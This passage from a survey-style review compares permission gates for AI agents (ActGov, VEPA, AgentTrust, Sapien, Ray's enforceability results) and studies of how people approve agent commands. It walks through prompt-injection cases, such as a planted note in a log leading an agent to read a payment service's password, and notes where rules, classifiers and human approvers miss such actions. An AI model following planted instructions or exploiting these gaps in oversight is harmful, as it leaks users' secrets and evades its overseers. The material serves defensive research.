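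5. When the rules stop changing much, administrators review and confirm them, and the policy is then fixed.

In symbols, the solver looks for facts r and a decision v such that

P(r, v) and not A(r, v)

where P(r, v) means that the rules produce decision v for those facts, and A(r, v) means that the decision meets the safety condition. If the condition prohibits sending data to an address found in untrusted text, for example, the solver looks for a case in which the rules would allow exactly that.

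The instructions to the drafting model also address the weakness in audit2allow. The model may use evidence from an attack only to remove or restrict permissions, and it may add permissions only on the basis of trusted user tasks. It may not write an exception for a particular test case.

The final policies are short. Zhang and colleagues list 19 rules, of which 16 apply to one benchmark and 11 to the other. One rule blocks a forced overwrite on GitHub unless the task calls for it. An administrator could read all 19 in one sitting, but would also need to know how the software determines each fact to understand them.

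On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents have to adapt their plans as they work, ActGov reduced successful attacks on an agent that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 8.6% to 0.7%. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 60.0% instead of 76.7%. With three other models, the completion rate fell by at most about three percentage points. With Progent, the earlier system that also uses a solver, the DeepSeek agent completed only 21.7% of ordinary tasks, and 1.4% of attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo, however, the same agent completed more tasks with Progent (81.6%) than with ActGov (75.5%), while 0.8% of attacks succeeded with Progent and none with ActGov.

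It is hard to tell how much the human review contributed. For the main results, GPT-5.5 drafted rules over ten rounds and people reviewed them. In another test, the researchers removed the review, had DeepSeek-V4-Pro draft the rules, halved the practice data and allowed only five rounds. Attack success stayed at 0.7%, but task completion fell from 60.0% to 53.3%. Any of those changes could explain the drop. The choice of drafting model clearly mattered, since the agent completed only about 30% of tasks under rules from either of two weaker models.

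The rules also transferred badly. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo policy to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks. When they applied the AgentDyn policy to AgentDojo, the agent completed 22.4%, compared with 75.5% under AgentDojo's own policy. An administrator's approval is therefore much less useful once the agent gets unfamiliar tools or tasks, and somebody has to repeat much of the process.

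### How VEPA changes its rules

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system with no administrator. The system keeps revising its rules while the agent works and uses the evidence to determine when each rule takes effect.

Like ActGov, VEPA describes each action in a fixed vocabulary. A model turns the action into a typed event, a record with eight parts: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Every field has a fixed list of values, including "unknown". If an agent wants to email a customer list to a supplier, the record might include these entries:

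| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| `action.type` | Send email |
| `data.sensitivity` | Confidential |
| `recipient.affiliation` | External |

A rule combines conditions on these fields with a decision. One example rule in the paper refuses any event in which the data is confidential and the recipient is external. Ordinary software applies the rule, but the model can still fill in the record incorrectly.

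Because the vocabulary is finite, software can determine whether two rules could ever disagree. Two rules r and r′ conflict if they give opposite decisions and at least one possible event matches both:

d(r) ≠ d(r′) and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) ≠ ∅

Suppose a model proposes a rule that allows every email to a supplier. A confidential email to an external supplier would match both this rule and the earlier refusal, so VEPA rejects the proposal and gives the model that email as a counterexample.

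The researchers also define a regression as a past case that the old rules decided correctly and the new ones don't. VEPA replays past cases to find regressions. It never accepts a conflict, but it may accept some regressions if the new rules fix enough other mistakes.

Each update works as follows:

1. The gate handles a batch of actions, and the correct decisions for some of them arrive afterwards.
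2. Software separates the cases that the rules decided correctly from those they got wrong or didn't cover.
3. A model proposes a change, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
4. A verifier, which is ordinary software, rejects invalid or conflicting rules.
5. Software scores each surviving set of rules on how well it repairs mistakes and how well it preserves correct decisions.
6. The model makes further changes to the best sets, up to 30 proposals in all.
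7. VEPA chooses the set whose lower score is highest.

For example, a set that scores 0.9 on repairs and 0.6 on preservation ranks below one that scores 0.75 and 0.8, because its lower score is 0.6 and the other set's is 0.75. During the search, VEPA drops a set only if another set is at least as good on both scores and better on one. This prevents the model from committing too early to one line of revision.

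A rule that passes these checks has no effect until VEPA activates it. VEPA counts the labelled cases in the rule's scope that agree with it and those that contradict it, and activates the rule when its estimated error rate is low enough. It deactivates the rule if later cases push the estimate back up. If the model edits a rule, VEPA recounts the evidence for the new scope. When no active rule matches an action, the gate can pass the action to a model.

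### What VEPA achieved

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on recorded agent sessions from three benchmarks. VEPA started with no rules, and in the main tests, after each batch, it received the correct decisions for half of the cases. The researchers measured quality with an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a gate allows unsafe actions or refuses safe ones.

| Test | VEPA | Best alternative | Actions that active rules covered by the end |
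| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASSEBench-Safety | 0.81 | 0.79 | About 80% |
| ATBench | 0.76 | 0.67 | About 88% |
| All three benchmarks mixed, 10 rounds | 0.86 | 0.80 | Not stated |
| Mixed, 20 rounds | 0.87 | 0.83 | Not stated |

VEPA also scored highest on the third benchmark, ASSEBench-Security, where its rules covered about 89% of actions by the end.

LiSA, which records lessons from feedback in ordinary language and has a model apply them, was the best alternative in the mixed tests. RIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm from 1995 that uses no language model to write its rules, scored 0.79 in the ten-round test. RIPPER used the same typed events as VEPA, so a good part of the benefit may come from describing actions in a fixed vocabulary.

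VEPA's main advantage over RIPPER may be stability. Of the cases that every system decided correctly before the updates, VEPA got 3.8% wrong afterward, compared with 8.5% for LiSA and 12.7% for RIPPER.

These scores cover only the actions that matched one of VEPA's active rules. The other systems judged the same actions, but VEPA's rules had in effect selected them, so they may have been easier than average. In a separate test, a model judged the remaining actions, and this combined system also did best on the full set.

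The researchers removed parts of VEPA one at a time to see which mattered. Removing the verifier lowered the score by 0.13. Using a simpler search that kept only the latest proposal lowered it by 0.04, and activating every verified rule immediately lowered it by 0.03. The 0.03 figure may understate the value of waiting for evidence before activating a rule, because the test counted every action without a matching rule as a mistake and so penalised VEPA for each rule it held back.

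### How many cases a rule needs

How much evidence should a rule have before it takes effect? The following calculation is an illustration and uses a stricter standard than VEPA's.

Suppose s labelled cases match a rule, and the rule's decision was correct in all of them. Before seeing any cases, treat every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, an assumption called a uniform prior. After s supporting cases, the probability that the rule's true error rate is above x is

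(1 − x)^(s+1)

Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound that the true error rate stays below with 95% probability:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/(s+1))

| Supporting cases, none contradicting | Middle estimate of the error rate | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | 78% |
| 3 | 16% | 53% |
| 9 | 7% | 26% |
| 13 | 4.8% | 19% |
| 58 | 1.2% | Just under 5% |

The middle estimate is the median, so the true rate is equally likely to be above or below it. "Don't ask again" can create a rule after one case, and `/fewer-permission-prompts` requires three. Counts this small would be very weak evidence on their own. These tools rely instead on the user's judgement or on a filter for read-only actions.

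VEPA also starts from a uniform prior, but it activates a rule when the median estimate of the rule's error rate falls below 5%. That takes 13 supporting cases, after which there is still a 49% chance that the true error rate is above 5%. Nguyen and colleagues chose this setting so that the rules could grow quickly from limited feedback, and they say it isn't a conservative bound. Under either standard, contradicting cases increase the number of supporting cases needed.

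| Contradicting cases | Supporting cases needed in VEPA | Supporting cases needed for a 95% bound of 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13 | 58 |
| 1 | About 32 | 91 |
| 2 | About 51 | 121 |

The developer in the earlier example had approved 25 pushes. If the final rule matched all 25 approvals and no refusals, its 95% upper bound would be about 11%. The rule would easily pass VEPA's threshold but fail the stricter one.

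These figures assume that the labels are correct and that future cases will resemble past ones. Approvals from somebody who clicks "yes" without reading aren't correct labels, and an agent with a new tool may produce very different cases. The calculation also assumes that the cases didn't influence the rule, but in VEPA they can, because the model drafts rules from some of the same cases that later count as support. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the counts optimistic. They suggest counting only cases that arrive after the rule exists, which would amount to a trial during which the rule has no effect, but rules would take longer to become active.

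The problem seems serious, judging by VEPA's own scores. The benchmarks had almost equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, so F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.86 mean that roughly a seventh to a quarter of the decisions were wrong, even though every active rule had an estimated error rate below 5%. Mistakes in turning actions into typed events, the lenient threshold and the reuse of cases probably all contributed to this gap.

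### What a human approver adds

The systems cover different parts of the promotion sequence.

| System | Conflict check | Replay | Trial without effect | Who approves | Withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| audit2allow | None | None | None | Administrator | Outside the tool |
| aa-logprof | None | None | Complain mode | Administrator | Disable or delete the profile |
| "Don't ask again" | None, but deny and ask rules override it | None | None | User | Remove the rule |
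| `/fewer-permission-prompts` | None, but deny and ask rules override it | None | None | User | Remove the rule |
| Codex's proposed rules | None, but the strictest rule applies | Optional test commands | None | User | Edit the rules file |
| ccmon | None, and the first matching rule applies | Last 5–12 decisions | Dry run | User | Switch the rule off |
| ActGov | Solver | Practice tasks | None | Administrator | Not described |
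| VEPA | Verifier | Labelled past cases | Until the evidence is sufficient | Nobody | Automatic |

VEPA is the only one that activates a rule without asking anyone, so it is a good test of what a person contributes.

A person reviewing a rule can consider cases that have not occurred. If a rule allows every push to a feature branch and all 58 supporting cases were ordinary pushes, there is almost no evidence about forced pushes. The calculated error rate applies only to the mix of actions seen so far. A developer who reads the rule can notice that it covers forced pushes and exclude them.

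A person can also consider how bad a mistake would be. An error rate of 4% might be acceptable for searching documentation but disastrous for paying invoices. VEPA can use a stricter threshold for allow rules than for refuse rules, although the researchers used the same one for both. VEPA has no separate threshold for payments.

Somebody with authority has to decide what an organisation wants, such as whether employees should send confidential files to a supplier, even if logs show that they have often done so. VEPA also can't learn a distinction that its vocabulary lacks. If no field records whether a supplier has signed a confidentiality agreement, more cases won't help, so a person has to notice the gap and add the field.

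VEPA still requires some human work because it needs correct labels. In the experiments, the labels came from the benchmarks. In a company, employees would probably have to supply many of them by judging single actions, which is the work that approving rules was meant to reduce. But they could judge only a sample of actions, and do so afterwards, so that no agent has to wait. With labels for 5% of cases instead of 50%, VEPA's score on the mixed benchmarks fell from 0.86 to 0.79.

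A company could use both kinds of check. It would show an administrator only the rules that pass an evidence threshold, and automatically withdraw any rule that later cases contradict. None of the eight systems does this. In VEPA's mixed test, far fewer rules met the evidence threshold than passed the verifier, so an administrator would have had a much shorter list to read.

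## Whether written rules can separate actions that look the same

Even a carefully approved rule fails if it lacks the information to tell a safe action from a risky one. Suppose a developer asks an agent why a payment service won't start. The agent suspects an outdated password, so it runs `kubectl get secret payments-db`, which retrieves the service's stored database password. The next day the developer asks it to summarize an error log. The log contains an instruction to collect passwords, planted by an attacker, and the agent follows it by running the same command.

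The argument that written rules can't handle such cases has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harmful actions have the same text as harmless ones.
2. A rule that uses only an action's text gives the same answer whenever the text is the same.
3. So no rule of this kind can block the theft and allow the debugging, and combining many such rules doesn't help.

When a theft and a harmless read use the same command, a gate that checks only the command's text can't separate them. If it always allows the command, it misses every theft, and if it always blocks the command, it blocks every harmless read. Deciding at random only trades one error for the other. For example, a gate that blocks the command 30% of the time would miss 70% of thefts and block 30% of harmless reads. The two error rates always add up to 100%.

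The argument's logic is sound, and its first premise is true. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a command to delete the file with ID 13, which may or may not be legitimate depending on who authorised it and why. But the argument applies equally to a model that receives only the command. It shows that a gate needs more information than the command's text, not that the gate has to be a model.

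### AgentTrust's rule-pack test

Yang, who built the self-teaching AgentTrust gate, makes the stronger claim that no number of hand-written rules can handle dangers that depend on intent. Yang published a test of this claim in June 2026.

AgentTrust already had 170 rules. Yang used development examples to write an additional pack of rules for cloud services, Kubernetes (software that runs services across many servers) and automated build systems. Yang then tested the rules on 189 other actions in eight categories. Each action had one correct verdict (allow, warn, block or review), and only an exact match counted.

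| Category | Danger lies in | Original rules | With the new pack | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting changes through the shell | Text | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| File settings | Both | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Cloud permissions and secrets | Both | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Sending data over the network | Intent | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Build systems | Intent | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| Software packages | Intent | 50% | 50% | 80% |
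| Monitoring | Intent | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Databases | Intent | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| All actions | | 48% | 56% | 85% |

Three of the five models that Yang tested as judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. The other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a DeepSeek model, scored 75.7% and 69.8%.

Yang takes the three unchanged categories (packages, monitoring and databases) as proof that rules can't determine intent from text. However, Yang wrote the new pack for cloud services, Kubernetes and build systems, so we would expect little change in those three even if good rules for databases were possible. Two other categories that Yang labels as intent-dependent did improve, by 12 and 13 percentage points.

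The error rates also count against the claim that dangerous and harmless actions look the same. With the new rules, the share of dangerous actions missed fell from 52.9% to 33.3%, while the false-positive rate stayed at 22.4%. If the actions had looked the same, the rules could have caught more of the dangerous ones only by blocking more of the harmless ones. The percentages fit a set of 87 dangerous and 58 harmless actions, which would mean the new rules caught 17 more dangerous actions with no net increase in false alarms.

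Most of the five pairs of actions Yang lists aren't identical. Yang describes only the Kubernetes pair as identical in every byte. In the database pair, the harmless command reads 100 rows, and the harmful one uses `COPY` to send a whole table to another program. A written rule can tell these two commands apart, although a rule writer may struggle to anticipate every way of copying a table.

The models' success is also hard to reconcile with an inherent limit on rules. Neither a model nor a rule can separate two identical records. So either the models received information that the rules didn't, or the records contained useful information that the rules didn't use.

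Yang also tested what the paper calls a maximally tuned set of rules, which scored 47.6%. Its distinguishing feature was four rules that match invented web domains, such as `evil.com`, from an older benchmark. Those rules are weak evidence of how well a determined rule writer could do.

The labels are a strength of the study, because a second person who wasn't an author also labelled the actions, without knowing the original verdicts. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This comparison tests the verdicts but not the division into text and intent. Yang alone designed the gate, drew that division, wrote the pack and decided when it was finished. The categories average only 24 actions each, and Yang deliberately made the set heavy on attacks, so the scores don't estimate performance in ordinary work.

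On Yang's older benchmark of 630 actions, the rules scored 95.4% and the best model alone scored 91.0%. The rules had an advantage, because Yang had patched them before that benchmark's original evaluation. The two results suggest that text rules work well on the kinds of cases their author has studied and poorly on unfamiliar ones. This is a good practical reason to use a model as a backup, but it doesn't show that the limit is permanent.

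### What a rule can use besides the text

People who defend written rules reply that the limit lies in the information a rule receives. A rule can also use facts about an action, such as:

- the destination of the data;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- the origin of an argument, such as a recipient's address;
- the permissions that go with the user's task.

Rules that allow certain destinations have to identify them precisely. In one of Yang's pairs, an attacker uploads stolen data to a folder they control on a storage service the company has approved. A rule that lists the service would allow the upload, but it would be blocked if the rule listed the company's own folders instead.

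Written rules can also use earlier actions to separate actions that look the same. The first version of AgentTrust had seven written patterns for dangerous sequences. One covered an agent that reads a file of passwords, encodes it and then posts something to the web, even though each step can be harmless on its own.

Whether an action should be allowed can also depend on which actions came before it and what they returned. *Sapien*, a Google system that writes a policy for each task, uses the example "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools would have to include `send_money`, and the agent could then send any amount to anyone. A Sapien policy requires the agent to look up the transactions first, and then allows a payment only if the recipient is a sender listed in them and the amount also appears there.

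To test such policies, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, they chose attacks that misused the tools the task needed. Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6% of the 212 attacks, while lists of permitted tools ruled out 32.4%. The gap was smaller on AgentDojo, where many attacks need a tool that the task doesn't. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of those attacks, and the lists ruled out 83–87%. The agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks under Sapien than with no policy.

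In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined written policies for customer service, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant, and found that ordinary software could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). All but five of those 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

That share probably overstates how much rules can do in general. Hong and colleagues chose two of the policies because their requirements were already precise, and had a model write the medical one. They also reviewed 55 safety benchmarks for general-purpose agents, including coding agents, and found none with a precise set of rules for the agent as a whole. An airline can list what its booking agent may do, but such a list is much harder to write for an agent that might get any task.

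### Where a model comes back in

But somebody or something has to supply these facts. *PL-Guard* (2026) notes that the part that applies the rules "can only reason from the facts it receives". A database can supply the owner of a ticket, as in the LeanGuard gate of Sankar and colleagues. But if a fact exists only in free text, a model usually has to extract it, as in VEPA and ActGov, so the gate still depends on a learned judgement made before it applies the rules.

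*Environment Steering* (2026) includes both rules that software can check and rules that rely on a model's judgment. One rule lets an agent put a product in a shopping cart only if the product's number came from the matching row of the customer's order history, which software can check by tracking the number. Another prohibits uploading files to GitHub if they contain a password-like key, and a model judges whether each file contains one.

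Permission is often the hardest fact to establish. *AIRGuard* (2026) points out that an email address can be valid, and can appear in a document the agent has read, but still belong to someone who shouldn't receive the data. The auto-mode misses that Anthropic examined also usually came from misjudging permission. Adding a field called "authorised" to a rule wouldn't make that judgement easier.

Still, it matters what the model is asked and what it reads. Sapien's model gets only the user's request and the tool descriptions when it writes a policy, so text planted in an email or web page can't influence the policy unless the user asked the agent to do tasks listed there. Later, the policy may use a model to check something narrow, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a particular document. If a planted note misleads that model, the fixed limits on the recipient and the number of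 emails still apply. The researchers calculated the figures above as if every such check had failed, so the fixed limits account for all the attacks ruled out.

The model can also make ordinary mistakes when it writes a policy. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". If the request is vague, Sapien writes a broad policy that may permit harmful actions.

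### One password, field by field

The payment service example shows how much each fact helps separate harmless actions from harmful ones. In the harmless case, the user wants to know why the service won't start. In the harmful case, the user wants a summary of the log, but the agent obeys the planted note.

| Fact | Debugging | Theft | How the gate could get it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command | `kubectl get secret payments-db` | The same | From the agent's request |
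| Sensitivity of the data | Secret | Secret | An administrator's label |
| Origin of the secret's name | The service's settings file | The planted note | Software that tracks where values came from |
| Task permission | Includes the service's secrets | Includes only the log | A form the user fills in, or a model that interprets the request |
| Destination of the password | The company's database | The attacker's website | A later action that sends it |
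| Purpose | Repair | Theft | No trusted record |

The sensitivity label doesn't separate the two reads, because the password is equally secret in both.

A rule based on origin can separate the actions, but only if someone has marked the settings file as trusted and the log as untrusted. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a rule language for agents, leaves such classifications to application developers. It also warns that a trusted tool can return text an attacker wrote. For instance, the tool that fetches the log may be reliable even though the log includes messages from strangers.

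These reads also differ in whether the task permits them. If the developer had opened a repair ticket for the payment service, software could grant access to only that service's secrets. If the developer only typed a request, a model has to decide which secrets it covers.

Now suppose the agent finds the planted note while debugging the payment service. The task already permits the read, and the secret's name appears in both the settings file and the note, so a rule can no longer use either fact to tell repair from theft.

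The password's destination can still separate actions that look the same. A gate can allow the agent to read the password and block a later attempt to send it outside the company. *SPA* (2026) describes a common way to do this, in which software combines the sensitivity labels of everything the model has read and checks each later call against the result. This is safe but crude, because after reading the password, the agent might be unable to post a harmless question on a public forum.

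*Data Flow Control* (2026) similarly criticizes guardrails that restrict tools or data without tracking where the data goes, because they also block safe actions. A finer gate would have to determine whether the forum question contains the password. Software can find an exact copy, but not every disguised or reworded version. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) therefore checks the destination first and sends the content to a separate checker only when necessary.

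The reply therefore works for much of this example, though it needs reliable labels and sometimes a later checkpoint. The objection to it holds for the free-text request and the disguised password. Nothing in the table directly shows the purpose, and a model that reads the conversation can only infer it.

### The theory in "What Can Be Enforced?"

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, turns this dispute into two mathematical results. The first concerns rules that never let a violation through and never block a permitted action. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a policy in this way only under two conditions:

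- every violation becomes definite at some particular action, so the gate can stop it there;
- the rules can recognise that action from the earlier actions and the facts available to them.

In Ray's example, an assistant handles email and payments. Software can enforce a daily limit on payments to each person, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. But a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients relies on a fallible judge to decide what counts as personal information. Software also can't guarantee that a confirmation will eventually follow every payment, because it has to allow or block each payment before the confirmation would arrive.

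The second result covers judges that make mistakes. Let I be the information that a gate receives, and let F(I, m) be the lowest false-positive rate that any gate can achieve with that information while missing at most a share m of violations. No rule, model or combination of models that uses only I can do better than F(I, m). If I′ contains everything in I and possibly more, then

F(I′, m) ≤ F(I, m)

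Because the theft and the harmless read use identical commands, a gate that has only the text must block both at the same rate. The smallest share of harmless reads it can block is therefore F(I, m) = 1 − m, where I is the information available to the gate and m is the largest share of thefts it may miss. For example, a gate that missed at most 10% of thefts would have to block at least 90% of harmless reads. Information about the origin or the destination can lower that figure.

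The inequality describes the best possible gate, but a particular model may still do worse with more context. Anthropic's classifier did worse when it was given the agent's messages and tool results.

Ray also tested identical actions directly, using 123 tasks from AgentDojo. Each task produced two records with the same action and instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. Three small models rated the risk of each record, and Ray counted how often they gave the unauthorised version the higher score, counting ties as half.

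| Judge | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Any judge that receives only the action | 0.500 |
| Model with 0.5 billion parameters, with the source | 0.500 |
| Model with 3 billion parameters, with the source | 0.561 |
| Model with 7 billion parameters, with the source | 0.967 |

Knowing the source of each request made it possible to separate actions that looked the same in Ray's test, but only the largest model used this information well. A one-line rule that blocked actions requested by untrusted output would have scored a perfect 1.000, because Ray defined the correct answers by the source field. Ray supplied the source for each case, but a real gate would have to determine it.

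Richer rule languages can make rules harder to analyze. Ray proves that no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything if the language includes two counters that can go up and down and lets rules test whether each is zero. A more restricted language, with counters that only go up, avoids this problem and can still express spending caps and rate limits.

### Classifiers have blind spots too

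Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content. On a small set of actions that Ray assembled, it flagged 85% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless actions. On AgentDojo, it flagged 54% of violations and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless actions. The AgentDojo set contained only 35 violations, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%.

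The false-positive rates are nearly the same, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the difference. Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful content only partly match violations of an agent's policy. An instruction to send someone money contains nothing offensive or obviously dangerous, and may be harmful only because an outsider wrote it. The AgentDojo test supplied the instructions without their source, so Llama Guard also lacked information that could separate harmful instructions from harmless ones that look the same. But some general-purpose models did better on the same text, so the missing source can't fully explain the difference.

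A weak judge can still stop attacks if it blocks enough tool calls. When Ray used the 3-billion-parameter model as a gate, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. The gate also blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%.

### Which method suits which action

The choice depends mainly on where the distinguishing fact is.

| What makes the action harmful | Example | Suitable check |
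| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognisable text | Making a storage folder public | A rule on the command |
| A fact in a trusted record | Cancelling another customer's ticket | A rule on that fact |
| The destination of sensitive data | Sending a password outside the company | A rule with data tracking |
| The meaning of a request or document | An email that misstates a report | A model with a narrow question, inside fixed limits |
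| A purpose that nobody recorded | Reading a password the task already permits | Limits on what can happen next, or a person |

Most of the important actions of a company's booking agent probably fall in the first three rows. A general coding agent will have many more in the last two, because its users describe new tasks in ordinary sentences and its shell commands can do almost anything. So it needs a model more often, although a rule is still better wherever a reliable fact is available.

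A fairer version of Yang's test could change this assessment. It would give the rules and the models the same facts, include rules for databases and packages, and have different people write the rules and the test cases. If the rules then matched the models, written rules would suit many more actions. If they still failed, it would more likely be because good rules are hard to write than because the rules lacked information.

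It would also help to compare how often a model fills in a single fact wrongly with how often it misjudges a whole action. If the two rates were similar, breaking the judgement into fields would make mistakes easier to trace but no less frequent. None of these studies measured how often identical commands in real agent logs deserve different answers. If such pairs are rare, a gate could send all of them to a person without causing many interruptions.

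## Whether people judge general rules better than single actions

Sending doubtful actions to a person only helps if that person reads the requests. Most permission prompts in Claude Code are for harmless commands, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. Users' 97% approval rate therefore doesn't show that they are careless. OpenAI's Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a command they should refuse.

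### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic published such a test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

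The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either auto mode or a tester could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person like these testers to auto mode would therefore have helped very little.

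The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Some of the decline could be because the later group included more people who click quickly, since they reach 50 prompts sooner.

The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. A developer would know the project better and might look more closely at a command that could delete their own work, but a developer with a deadline might look less closely. The study didn't measure how often the testers or auto mode would have refused harmless commands. The study is good evidence that people can stop reading prompts, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to developers at work.

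Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier, is closer to ordinary work but harder to interpret. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). "Serious" meant at least 7 out of 10, about the level of deleting rows from a production database. Such harm was also more common with manual approval at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

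Users chose their own mode, which is one problem with the comparison. Another is that the percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced ten seriously harmful sessions out of the same total number of sessions. If the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto-mode sessions, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.5%, even though the two modes did equal harm.

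### The approval game

People catch a much larger share of threats when they expect danger. Alex Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. His scalex.dev article, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed about one threat in three, while Anthropic's testers missed about six in seven.

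The two results aren't directly comparable, because about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, the players knew to look for them, and the game penalised mistakes. Still, the game result shows that many people can recognise a dangerous command when they are trying to.

Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of those that went beyond the agent's task, such as reading a file of cloud passwords. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. It runs whatever the project's `package.json` file lists under "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script just above the prompt, so most players either didn't read it or didn't see the danger.

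Players also blocked many safe commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes the output of an earlier build, 45% of the time. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

Misses fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a run. Wauters sees some sign of fatigue in this, but notes that players may also have been rushing because time was running out.

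### Why developers stop reading

Developers describe the same decline in their own work. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, but 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. These are self-reports, so the true rates of carelessness are probably higher.

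One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Another said they had cared about permissions at first but stopped after seeing enough similar requests. The researchers conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. This is a problem for software that learns from past choices, such as Wu and colleagues' prototype.

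In the survey, 76.6% of respondents also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This could help them catch an obvious deletion, but not a harmful script with a familiar name.

### What people do with broader decisions

Claude Code can also ask the user to approve a plan for a whole task. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. One explanation is that users are more attentive to plans because plans describe work they care about and appear less often.

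The other explanation is that a plan gives users more to disagree with. A user might reject one because it uses the wrong library or changes too many files, without considering whether it is dangerous. Measuring how well users catch dangerous steps would require planting them in some plans. Unlike a general rule, a plan also covers only one task and names the steps.

The rules people write are discouraging. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as `python` or `node`, which run any code the agent gives them. If these are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a shell rule had one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of rule writers, about half did.

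OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Besides the rules that allowed every `python` command, Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent without approval checks or a sandbox.

These rules are over-broad if they permit actions that the users who created them would have refused. But those users may have understood the scope and accepted it to stop the prompts. In the small user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. A fair test of rule approval would show people what a narrow proposed rule covers and give them time to consider it, but most of these users probably had neither that information nor that time.

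### Experiments on people who set rules

No experiment seems to have shown people a proposed rule for an agent and then checked whether they knew what it would allow. The closest is the experiment mentioned earlier from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which policies written by users blocked less overreach, meaning actions outside the assigned task. Yan analysed data from 113 people who don't work in the software industry.

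Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. One group reviewed every action. A second group reviewed only the actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

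| | Approved every action | Saw what the model referred | Set their own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After adjustment, the group with rules stopped 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval about 8 to 32 points). Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but the gap was similar in the original randomized sample.

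The rules caused little of this. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at a prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about how people answer prompts after choosing to be asked.

Rules settled 46 cases and stopped 31 of them (67%), slightly better than the 60% for people who approved every action. But cautious people were probably more likely to choose "never", and the "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks needed.

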